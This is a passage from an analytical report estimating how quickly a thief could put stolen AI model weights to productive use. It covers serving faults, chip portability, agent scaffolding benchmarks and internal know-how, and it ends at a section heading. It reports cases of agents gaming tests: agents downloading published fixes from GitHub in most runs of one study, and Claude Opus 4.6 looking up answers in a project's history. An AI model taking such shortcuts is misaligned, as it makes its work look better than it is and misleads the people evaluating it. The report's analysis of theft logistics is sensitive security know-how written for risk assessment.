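A thief could also repeat each task until it succeeds. At the success rates in the table, a 50-step task would take an average of 1.7 attempts with the good copy and 4.6 with the worse one. The thief could therefore compensate for lower quality by using nearly three times as much computing power, if it could recognise a successful result. The extra attempts would use chips that could have run other copies of the model, and the number of copies the thief's chips can run is a separate limit.

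The loss can be hard to detect. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports a trial of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on difficult science questions. Its average score varied from 74% to 80% depending on the prompt and sampling settings, but the test was too small for these differences to be statistically significant. A serving fault that lowered the score by a few points could easily go unnoticed within that range.

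More testing would solve the noise problem. By a standard calculation, about 770 scored steps from each copy would give an 80% chance of telling a 99% success rate from a 97% one. But the thief also needs to know that the developer's copy scores 99%. If the developer sells public access to the model, the thief can send the same questions to that service and compare the answers. The thief can't do this with an unreleased model, which may be the most valuable kind to steal.

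### How long it has taken other people

The clearest case of people checking stolen weights against the original followed the October 2022 leak of an image-generating model and some code from the company NovelAI. Within days, users were running the model in free software. They tested their copies by generating a picture of Asuka, a character from a Japanese cartoon series, with a fixed prompt and a fixed random starting point. A correct copy reproduced the reference picture almost exactly. A copy with wrong settings still drew a good picture, but it didn't match the reference, so users who checked only whether the picture was attractive would have missed the error.

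Meta released the language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, by Willison, reports that someone posted an unofficial download link within a few days. About a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that could run the model on a laptop. He and other users could draw on Meta's public code and a paper describing the architecture. Most of them were pleased that the model ran at all, so the episode is weak evidence of how long it takes to reach parity with the original setup.

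Size has not been much of an obstacle since then. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights, on 6 November 2025. That same day, Willison (2025) quoted the developer Awni Hannun, who was running it on two Apple desktop computers at about 15 tokens a second. Hannun reported that the model lost no quality, because Moonshot had trained it for 4-bit weights. But he demonstrated this with a single output of about 3,500 tokens, which is far too little to establish that quality was unchanged. Two desktops running at that speed would also do very little research.

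Commercial hosts offer better evidence, because they have professional engineers and customers who complain. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025. Ten days later, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) described a comparison of eleven hosts on a mathematics competition. Six had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, 36.7%. Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored requests for high reasoning effort and always used medium. Azure fixed this within days, and by 20 August eight of the eleven hosts then in the comparison had reached 93.3%, though Amazon and Google had not.

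Most hosts matched the best score within about two weeks, though some took longer. OpenAI gave them a compatibility test and a guide to checking their set-ups. Durner, a software blogger, ran security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b and found that results could differ by 10 percentage points or more even between two common combinations of chip and software.

The Gemma faults took a similar time to find. The Hans published their list two weeks after Google's release, with one important fix still unfinished. They had Google's code and technical report, although the report appeared to contain a typo in the message format. Google also helped them. In *Dont download, google scuttled this model*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a member of the Gemma team mentions having been in touch with Daniel Han "over the last few weeks".

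Moonshot helps its hosts more. It gives them early access to test models, works with the makers of open-source serving programs and publishes reference scores for its own service. It also recommends settings, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*. Its full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Testing therefore takes little time or hardware for a host that has the reference scores. But because of early access, some hosts start work before the public release, so the time from release to a working service understates how long they needed.

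By August 2026, outsiders could run at least some of the largest open-weight models as well as their makers did. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the official weights of three models itself, following each developer's instructions, and compared commercial hosts with these reference copies on tool use, science questions and long documents. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, matched the reference. DeepSeek's own service scored only slightly higher than Artificial Analysis's copy. Matching the developer's results therefore doesn't require its staff or machines, though a comparison made at one point in time can't show how many days each host needed to do so.

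Results for the other two models varied more between hosts. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, by then a year old, scored 22% on the tool-use test, against 37% for the reference. With GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, the hosts with the strictest limits cut the model off before it had finished reasoning, so they scored half the reference score or less on science questions. Hosts often impose such limits to save money. A thief interested in research could choose not to, so these scores probably overstate how hard it is to serve a model well.

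These cases suggest that an established laboratory with the developer's instructions could reach parity within weeks, perhaps days. A thief without those instructions would have to work out settings that the hosts could look up, and could not ask the developer to correct a faulty file. I expect this to add weeks for a competent laboratory, and more for a team that had never served a large model.

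### The developer gets it wrong too

Anthropic has the code, the instructions and the people who wrote them, and still served its own models badly for several weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults:

- From 5 August 2025, some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change on 29 August, the share climbed to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September.
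- On 25 August, a wrong setting on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to very unlikely tokens. Some users saw Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
- A change to the sampling code in the same week exposed a fault in the *compiler*, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. The most likely token sometimes vanished from consideration. Anthropic reversed this change for one model on 4 September and for another on 12 September.

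The compiler fault was especially hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. A thief who had the code but didn't know its history could easily make the same mistake.

Anthropic's usual tests missed all of this, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the test scores were noisy. Anthropic investigated after users complained. A thief running a model in secret would have far fewer users to notice problems, and no developer's service to compare the model with.

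However, the faults arose partly because Anthropic was trying to serve millions of people as efficiently as possible. It runs Claude on three families of chips, divides requests among groups of servers and uses shortcuts to save time. The faulty sampling operation was one of these shortcuts, and Anthropic replaced it with an exact version that was slightly less efficient. A thief with one kind of chip and a few hundred users could choose the slower, simpler option from the start. The post-mortem is therefore good evidence that serving faults can go unnoticed for weeks, but weaker evidence that a thief would have the same ones.

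### Moving to a different family of chips

Serving software contains many small programs written for a particular family of chips. Most public software targets Nvidia's chips first. A thief who relies on another family, such as Huawei's Ascend, has to use different versions of these programs or write new ones.

Much of this software exists for Ascend, but it doesn't do everything the Nvidia version does. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend, describes the version of vLLM for these chips as a separate, fast-changing codebase that replaces substantial parts of the original. Which features work depends on the version, so settings that run a model correctly on Nvidia chips may not work on Ascend.

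Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, are more positive, calling Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its low-level programs. At the start of December, it published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (2026), that code was already handling large-scale traffic and covers communication, memory and scheduling as well as the calculations.

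DeepSeek has shown that a skilled laboratory can serve a large model on Ascend at scale, although the field study shows that the public software still needs care. Shan and Patel stress that neither DeepSeek nor Huawei could have served the model this way alone, because Huawei lacked a frontier laboratory and DeepSeek lacked chips. A thief could reuse much of the published code, but would need new versions of some calculations if the stolen model had an unfamiliar architecture. DeepSeek adapted the software to a model it had designed, so its engineers never had to guess how the model was supposed to work.

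Before these releases, moving a model to Ascend might have taken an outside team months. A Chinese laboratory that already serves its own models on the chips could now probably do it in weeks, although none of these sources gives a time for such a move. Training is harder. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, reports that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded at running models but struggle with training them.

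### Weights without the architecture code

Everyone in the cases above knew the model's architecture, or had code that implemented it. A thief who copied nothing but the weights of an unreleased model might not. Estimates of how much this matters vary enormously. In *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, a forum discussion,

 one contributor guesses that recovering a working model could take anywhere between "many person-months and millions of person-years". Most of that time would go on reinventing the developer's algorithms, so the answer depends on how many new ideas the architecture contains.

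Another contributor to the same discussion thinks the file reveals more. The file lists the model's blocks of numbers with their sizes and often with helpful names, and an engineer can guess a good deal from these. If the model uses a standard activation function throughout, an engineer could identify it fairly quickly by trying the known ones and comparing test scores. Banerjee, in *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, likewise assumes that stolen weights reveal the architecture, though not much else.

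The Gemma faults show how this optimism could be wrong. A thief can't tell from the size of a block of numbers which version of an activation function the developer used, or how finely the software should round each token's position. Gemma's first users had a technical report and official code, and still got such details wrong. But the Hans became suspicious because the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, didn't look right. A thief could notice serious mistakes the same way, without the developer's help. This would work less well for small faults, or for a new kind of calculation that nobody outside the company had thought of.

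The estimate of millions of person-years therefore seems to apply only to a model whose design differs radically from anything published. The lower end, "many person-months", is more believable for a model made mostly of familiar parts. If that means 20 person-months, a team of ten could finish in about two months, assuming they could divide the work evenly.

Several people in the discussion doubt that a thief would end up with the weights but none of the code. They argue that a thief who could take the weights could very likely take at least part of the code too, and that the rest of the architecture would then be fairly easy to work out. This is plausible because the developer needs both to run the model, and so has reason to keep them close together. The code that runs a model is also much smaller than the codebase used to research and train it. A thief who had the running code would face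 a delay closer to that of the commercial hosts, and could then turn to putting the model to use.

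## The scaffolding that turns the model into a working agent

A thief who can run the stolen model correctly still needs scaffolding before the model can do research. Anyone can download good scaffolding for free, but the developer's own may suit the model better. When researchers ran the same models in different scaffolds, some found almost no change in scores, while others found gaps of more than 20 percentage points.

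### How an agent works through a task

Suppose an agent has to find out why a small training run keeps crashing after an hour. The scaffolding first assembles the text the model will read. This text contains *instructions*, such as the project's conventions and when to ask for help, and *tool definitions*, which give each tool's name and purpose and the exact format a request must take. The task follows, along with any notes from earlier sessions.

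The model sends a request to read the run's log. The scaffolding checks the request against the agent's *permissions*, which might let it read any file but require a person's approval for a run on hundreds of chips. The log is 200,000 lines long, so the scaffolding returns only the last few hundred and a note on where to find the rest. Those lines show that the machine ran out of memory, and the model requests the code that loads the data. Each request and its result stay in the conversation, so the model has more text to read at every step.

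After many steps, the conversation may outgrow the *context window*, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. *Context management* deals with this, often by replacing the older part of the conversation with a summary. If the summary omits a failed attempt, such as loading smaller batches of data, the model may waste another hour repeating it.

*Memory* is what an agent keeps beyond one conversation, usually as files of notes, and it can mislead the agent as well as help it. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents experience from other tasks while they worked on long AI development problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017.

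A simple scaffold stops when the model outputs a message that the crash is fixed, while a more thorough one runs the tests first. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that agents had roughly twice the odds of solving a programming task if they ran tests after their last change to the code. This may be partly because agents test more when the work is already going well, so forcing every agent to test might raise the odds by less.

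The permissions also protect the quality of the work, though a thief might be tempted to leave them out. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) at first gave their agents web access while testing them on known software faults. In 71% of the attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from the code-sharing site GitHub. Liu and Han threw those runs away and cut off the web. A thief who didn't notice such shortcuts would think the model was doing far better than it was.

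Larger projects also need *coordination*. If one agent divides the work among several others, the scaffolding has to give each its own copy of the code and combine what they produce.

### Tests that found a large loss

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains from a developer's own scaffolding. Its test scenarios, which include building a game from scratch and researching a company, take an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens each. On ten of them, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.3% in Anthropic's scaffold, 50.8% in the researchers' own and 47.1% in OpenAI's. The researchers take this as a sign that Anthropic trained the model to suit Anthropic's tools and instructions.

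However, GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points from OpenAI's scaffold, so models don't always gain much from their own developer's scaffold. Ten scenarios is also a small sample. If they count equally, two of them going from complete failure to complete success would raise the average by 20 points.

The gaps between scaffolds are even wider on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the leaderboard's programming tasks in SWE-agent, a scaffold for software engineering, and 34% in a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly 48 percentage points. Neither scaffold came from the models' developers, so these results show how much an unsuitable scaffold can hurt performance, but not how much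 a model loses without its developer's scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a more direct comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 55.4% of them in Claude Code and 45.9% in the scaffold that the benchmark uses for every model. Scaffolds also affect scores outside programming. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, in which changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points.

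Zhang and colleagues built three scaffolds of increasing sophistication and tested three models with them. The simplest scaffold couldn't shorten the conversation, retry a failed tool call or check the result. On 100 programming tasks, each model scored 8.5 to 13 points higher with the fullest scaffold than with the simplest. Switching models within the same scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points, so Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolding often affects performance more than the choice of model. But they had deliberately chosen models with very similar scores, which limited how much difference switching models could make.

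### Tests that found a small loss

Many comparisons run each combination of model and scaffold only once. This is a problem because an agent rarely does exactly the same thing twice. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of an unchanged set-up differed by up to 6 points. They therefore repeated some of their own runs with nothing changed, to see whether a new scaffold made more difference than rerunning the old one.

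One study tested seven models in Claude Code and two open-source scaffolds, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model just one tool, a command line, and has no context management. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the tasks, the same as rerunning one scaffold. Averaged over the seven models, no scaffold was clearly better than another.

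The results for Claude Opus 5.5 come closest to testing a stolen leading model. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three Claude Code runs, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On 391 easier tasks, it solved 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

A loss of 2 points raises the share of failed tasks from 4.9% to 6.9%. A project that needed ten such tasks to succeed in a row would finish about 60% of the time in Claude Code and 49% in mini-SWE-agent. The true gap is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.4 to 3.9 points.

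Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The best and worst scaffolds were less than 2 points apart for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and 7.5 points apart for Inkling. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 32% for the choice of task.

The 0.3% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the three models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, leaving little variation to explain. Even the choice of model accounted for only 2.7% of it. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode but 21 in Pi, another open-source scaffold.

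The choice of public scaffold also made little difference on longer office tasks. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 investment-banking tasks that take a banker five hours on average. Across three open-source scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 52.9% and 53.2%, and GPT-5.2 between 54.5% and 56.7%. Each score is an average of three runs, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. The study didn't include Anthropic's or OpenAI's own scaffolds, so it shows only that good public scaffolds perform about equally well.

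A developer's own scaffolding sometimes does worse than another scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, collects results from the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a command line. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 76.4% in Meta-Harness, a scaffold that a program had optimised. GPT-5, by contrast, did best in OpenAI's Codex.

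The table compares each developer's scaffolding with the best alternative that the source reports.

| Model and test | Developer's scaffold | Best alternative | Advantage of the developer's | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, AgencyBench (ten scenarios) | 71.3% | 50.8% | 20.5 | *AgencyBench* |
| GPT-5.2, AgencyBench (ten scenarios) | 58.7% | 57.4% | 1.3 | *AgencyBench* |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 55.4% | 45.9% | 9.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
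| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 77.6% | 3.3 | Guo and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5.5, SWE-bench Verified (easier tasks) | 95.1% | 93.4% | 1.7 | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 5.5, SWE-bench Verified (hard tasks) | 80.7% | 84.4% | −3.7 | Liu and Han |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 58.0% | 76.4% | −18.4 | Guo and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.4% | 80.2% | −20.8 | Guo and colleagues |

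Comparing with the best alternative scaffold makes sense because a thief could try several and keep the best. But it somewhat overstates how good the alternatives are, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. Teams that submit to a leaderboard may also have tuned their scaffolds to that kind of task. Even so, a strong model in a well-chosen public scaffold probably loses less than 5 points on ordinary programming tasks, and may lose nothing.

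### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how badly the worst scaffold in each comparison performed. Liu and Han describe a study in which the same scaffold and model scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. A thief who judged a scaffold by its early results could easily reject a good one.

Stronger models also seem to rely less on their scaffolds. Guo and colleagues list scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, scores with open-source scaffolds range from 73.2% to 77.6%, and the lowest is from the older Opus 4. With Opus 4.5, mini-SWE-agent, which is roughly 100 lines of code, came within a point of the much more elaborate OpenHands. Part of the narrowing may occur because scores have less room to spread as they approach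 100%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolding will still matter as models improve, because even a very capable model can't use information that the scaffolding has dropped from the conversation. They also point out that scaffolds have become more complex as models have improved. But added complexity doesn't always help. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold, in which a fixed model's score didn't improve significantly while token use nearly doubled.

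Evidence is mixed on whether long tasks are more sensitive to the scaffolding, though they should be, because they give it more chances to lose something important. AgencyBench and BankerToolBench both have long tasks, but the first shows a very large gap for one model and the second shows almost none. The kind of work may matter as much as its length. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank models, on a scale where higher numbers mean more agreement. The figure was 0.15 for a web-browsing test and 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce published computational results. Both estimates are very uncertain, but CORE-Bench Hard is much closer to AI research.

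*Beyond Final Scores* is closer still, with 36 tasks that give agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve something such as a model or software for AI chips. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code did these tasks both in Claude Code and in their developers' scaffolds. Their best results out of three attempts hardly differed between scaffolds, but their results varied less between attempts in the developers' scaffolds.

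Repeated attempts can make up for this, as they can for a serving fault. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.66 per attempt, while the best of three averaged 0.77. Each attempt cost about $16.50 at public prices, so three cost around $50. But these tasks had an automatic score that showed which attempt was best, and much real research has no such score.

The choice of scaffold often affects how many tokens a model uses more than how often it succeeds. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks with each of two models. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40. Dan and colleagues found a smaller gap with Kimi K3, which used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent.

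Doubling token use might be a nuisance for a developer with plenty of chips, but it would halve the research a thief could get from chips that are already busy. Liu and Han found that no single scaffold used the fewest tokens with every model, because token use depends on how long the standing instructions are, how much of the conversation the scaffold keeps, and how many steps the model takes. The thief would have to measure token use with the stolen model.

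### When a model has learned particular tools

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use whatever tools its training tasks provide. The model may come to rely on certain tool names, or a certain way of editing a file, and do worse when these change. Liu and Han cite research by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models trained further on records from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another. Scores for the same models without that training varied far less.

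Some models perform clearly better in one scaffold than in another, and the reason is not always obvious. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gave four models 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15 points higher in Codex. Neither model came from Anthropic or OpenAI, the companies that make these scaffolds. A developer may have trained its model to work with another company's tools, as *AgencyBench* suggests for two open-weight models that did well in Anthropic's scaffold.

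A bad match can also come from a simple fault. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other scaffolds in Liu and Han's larger set of tasks. Many of the model's replies had hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't continue them. A thief who read through the failed attempts would probably find this fault quickly. Habits from training are harder to change, but the thief could adapt the scaffold's tools to resemble those the model was trained with, or train the model to use new ones.

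A stolen model's developer may have trained it to use private research tools, for example to start training runs or search old experiments. The thief might not know what those tools were called or what they returned, a problem these tests don't cover. Without its usual tools, the model could call tools that the request hadn't offered, as Kimi K2 sometimes did in the vLLM tests.

There is good reason to doubt that this would be a serious obstacle, because Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the hard tasks with only a command line as with Claude Code's specialised tools. A command line can start training runs, search files and call almost any other program, and every AI laboratory already uses one. If the stolen model can work this way, the thief only needs to explain any commands of its own in the model's instructions. This may be harder for older or smaller models, but a thief who wants to automate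 research is less likely to target them.

### What anyone can already download

OpenCode, OpenHands, Goose, Pi and mini-SWE-agent are all open source. Together they provide tools, instructions, context management and the basic loop. They also improve without any effort from the thief, since popular scaffolds release more than two versions a day, according to research that Liu and Han cite.

Claude Code isn't open source, but people can use it with other companies' models. Liu and Han ran six such models in Claude Code, using a layer that translates between the formats. A thief could therefore get the scaffold that Anthropic offers its customers without having to steal it. A leak of the source code would mostly help someone who wanted to modify the scaffold or study how it handles long conversations.

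Installation can still cause trouble. Two of the scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tested wouldn't install on some of the test machines until the researchers added missing software. Both also came with a version of a common program that differed from the one the grading system used, which spoiled 13 of 5,778 attempts. Problems like these take engineers hours or days to fix, and they are much the same for a stolen model as for any other.

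Far less is publicly known about the platforms that developers use to run thousands of research agents together. The comparisons above mostly tested one agent on one task at a time. The closest thing to a measurement of teamwork is a result that Zhang and colleagues cite, in which adding a second agent to search the code raised scores on SWE-bench Pro by about 2 points. We can infer very little from that about a system like Anthropic's, which ran more than 30,000 agents at once.

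Coordination could matter more at that scale. If 1,000 agents each picked one of 1,000 equally promising ideas at random, without knowing what the others had picked, they would try only about 632 different ideas on average, and more than a third of them would repeat another agent's work. Copies of the same model would probably pick similar ideas, which would make the overlap worse. A shared list of claimed ideas would prevent most of this. But the platform also has to decide which agents get scarce chips, pass useful findings to the right agents, and stop a mistaken result from spreading through hundreds of later experiments.

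People outside the companies that run these platforms don't know how much a good one adds. It might account for much of their models' productivity, or it might be mostly ordinary software for scheduling work. In the Anthropic project that The Next Web described, nine agents shared their findings on a forum. That setup doesn't sound hard to reproduce, but it could fail with thousands of agents.

### What the thief would have to build

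An established laboratory has the least to do. It mainly has to test the stolen model in its own scaffolding and fix whatever doesn't fit, and it may already have a platform for running many agents. Choosing well between scaffolds takes many test tasks. Liu and Han estimate that 45 tasks would reveal a true gap of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a gap of 5 points 80% of the time. A laboratory could run several hundred tasks in parallel, so the testing probably takes days rather than months.

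A state programme without a frontier laboratory could begin with public scaffolding and soon have single agents writing and testing code. It would then have to connect them to its own systems for running experiments, decide what they may do without approval, and build something to coordinate them. Coordination takes more work as the number of agents grows, and that number depends on how many chips the programme can spare. A few engineers could probably coordinate 50 agents with a task list and a shared folder of notes. Thousands of agents would need a purpose-built platform, and the engineers would have few public examples to learn from.

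Both thieves would also have to write instructions for the agents. Public scaffolds include general ones, such as how to edit a file or when to run tests, but the thief's own staff would have to write down what only they know, such as which of their datasets is faulty.

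## Internal codebases and unwritten know-how

An agent learns much of what it needs to know about a laboratory's work by reading the laboratory's files. A developer's codebase contains programs, records of old experiments, default settings, documentation and conventions. A thief who takes only the weights gets none of these, but if the thief is an established laboratory, it has its own versions and may have little need for the developer's.

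### What a codebase holds besides code

Records of failed experiments can save a lot of work. Suppose one new idea in ten improves a model. An agent that proposes only untried ideas needs about 100 experiments to find ten improvements. If half of its proposals repeat old failures because it lacks the records, it needs about 200. The real saving would be smaller because some old results no longer apply. For example, an idea that failed in a small model might work in a larger one.

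A training program's many default settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, are also a kind of record, because researchers often choose them after a long series of tests. Anyone who later starts a run with the defaults benefits from those tests, even without knowing about them.

Documentation explains how to use the programs and which ones to avoid. Conventions include how to name a run and where to save its results. A model can look up both during a task, or it may have learned them in training if the developer trained it on internal code.

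| In the developer's codebase | Value to an established laboratory | Value to a state programme without a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Records of failed experiments | Some, though it has its own records | High, because it has few of its own |
| Default settings | Some, though it has tuned its own to its models and chips | High, though it could start from published settings |
| Documentation | Little, because it describes other software | Little, unless the programme rebuilds that software |
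| Conventions | Almost none | Almost none |

An established laboratory that steals a model mainly needs good documentation of its own software, because the model has no information about which staff could explain it. A laboratory that already uses agents has probably written much of this documentation for its existing model.

### How models cope with unfamiliar code

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a programming benchmark, offers some evidence of how much worse models perform on code they have never seen. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 codebases. The public set has 731 problems from open-source projects, which models may have trained on. Another 276 come from the private codebases of 18 start-ups, which models are unlikely to have trained on. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

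Models do worse on the private set. In the table, the results for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 come from *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs' results page for the benchmark. The others come from Morph, which sells AI services to programmers and reproduces Scale's later scores.

| Model | Public set | Private set | Private score as a share of public |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 78% |
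| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 73% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 81% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 91% |

These models lost between 9% and 35% of their public score. Claude Opus 4.6's drop is within the margin of error, but GPT-5.4's is well outside it. Some comparisons show much larger drops, such as GPT-5's from 41.8% to 14.9%. This is probably because the public runs allowed more steps, so the comparison shouldn't count as evidence about unfamiliar code.

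Even the fairer comparisons are hard to interpret, partly because the start-up problems may be harder. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* also estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to Morph, agents can also look up the solution in a project's saved history, and one user found Claude Opus 4.6 doing so in 21 of 100 tasks. If agents could do this more easily in the public set, the drop would look bigger than it is.

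The private set's scores also show only how models handle unfamiliar code after people have written down the relevant know-how. Deng and colleagues had people rewrite each problem, list its requirements and, where necessary, give the names that the tests expected, so that models wouldn't fail because of missing information. This limitation would matter to a thief because finding out the requirements can be a large part of the work in a real laboratory.

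Understanding a codebase can be harder than changing it. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* tests models on questions about large open-source codebases that simple exploration can't answer. The best score in May 2026 was 45%, from GPT-5.5 in Codex. Stronger models have come out since, but a stolen model might still fix a fault without understanding the system around it.

### When people know the code better than the model does

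*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in codebases that they knew very well but their AI tools didn't. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

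With AI, the programmers took 19% longer. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Researchers at an established laboratory would be in a similar position on the day a stolen model arrived, and they might also believe the model was helping them when it wasn't.

But the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were much weaker than any model that could automate research. Becker and colleagues warn that many of the likely causes were specific to the setting. METR (2026) followed up with 57 programmers and newer tools. The ten who had taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new participants took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

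METR calls these results unreliable because the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI were often missing from the study. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

Familiarity doesn't easily explain the follow-up results either. The new participants came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. If large, unfamiliar codebases were the main obstacle for AI tools, these programmers should have gained more than the returning ones, but their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals overlap too much to be sure of this difference. Still, the two trials together suggest that better models have at least reduced the slowdown, so unfamiliar code would probably hinder a modern stolen model less than the 2025 result implies.

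### Where a developer keeps its know-how

RAND's report on research know-how covers much more than the codebase. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for new techniques, methods and design know-how that improve AI systems. Developers keep these in code and documents, pass them on in conversation, and carry them in their heads. Four properties affect how hard an insight is to protect:

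- **Complexity and size.** Someone can explain a small trick in a few sentences, but a whole training system is much harder to pass on.
- **Access.** An insight that many employees need for their work is more likely to leak than one that a small team keeps to itself.
- **Medium and location.** An insight may be in code, a slideshow, the weights or someone's memory.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can infer some insights from a model's behaviour, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

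Some of the most valuable insights are also the easiest to pass on. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that the attention mechanism in the *transformer*, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A competitor may therefore learn a developer's big ideas without stealing anything, but still not know the thousands of small choices that make the developer's systems work well.

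Two other properties determine how much an insight is worth to someone else. *Transferability* is how easily it applies to other models, chips or tasks. A setting that suits one developer's chips might be useless on a thief's. *Shelf life* is how long an insight remains an advantage before others discover it or something better replaces it. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this can be weeks or years.

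An insight's value can fade quickly. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a technique that halves it again is worth about eight months of ordinary progress. A thief who took six months to reconstruct the technique might find that another laboratory had already published something similar.

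For a laboratory equipped to use it, an insight can be more valuable than a stolen model because it can improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the example of *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every language model they trained afterwards. Missing insights may therefore limit a thief's later progress more than they delay the first use of the stolen model.

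### Could the weights contain the know-how?

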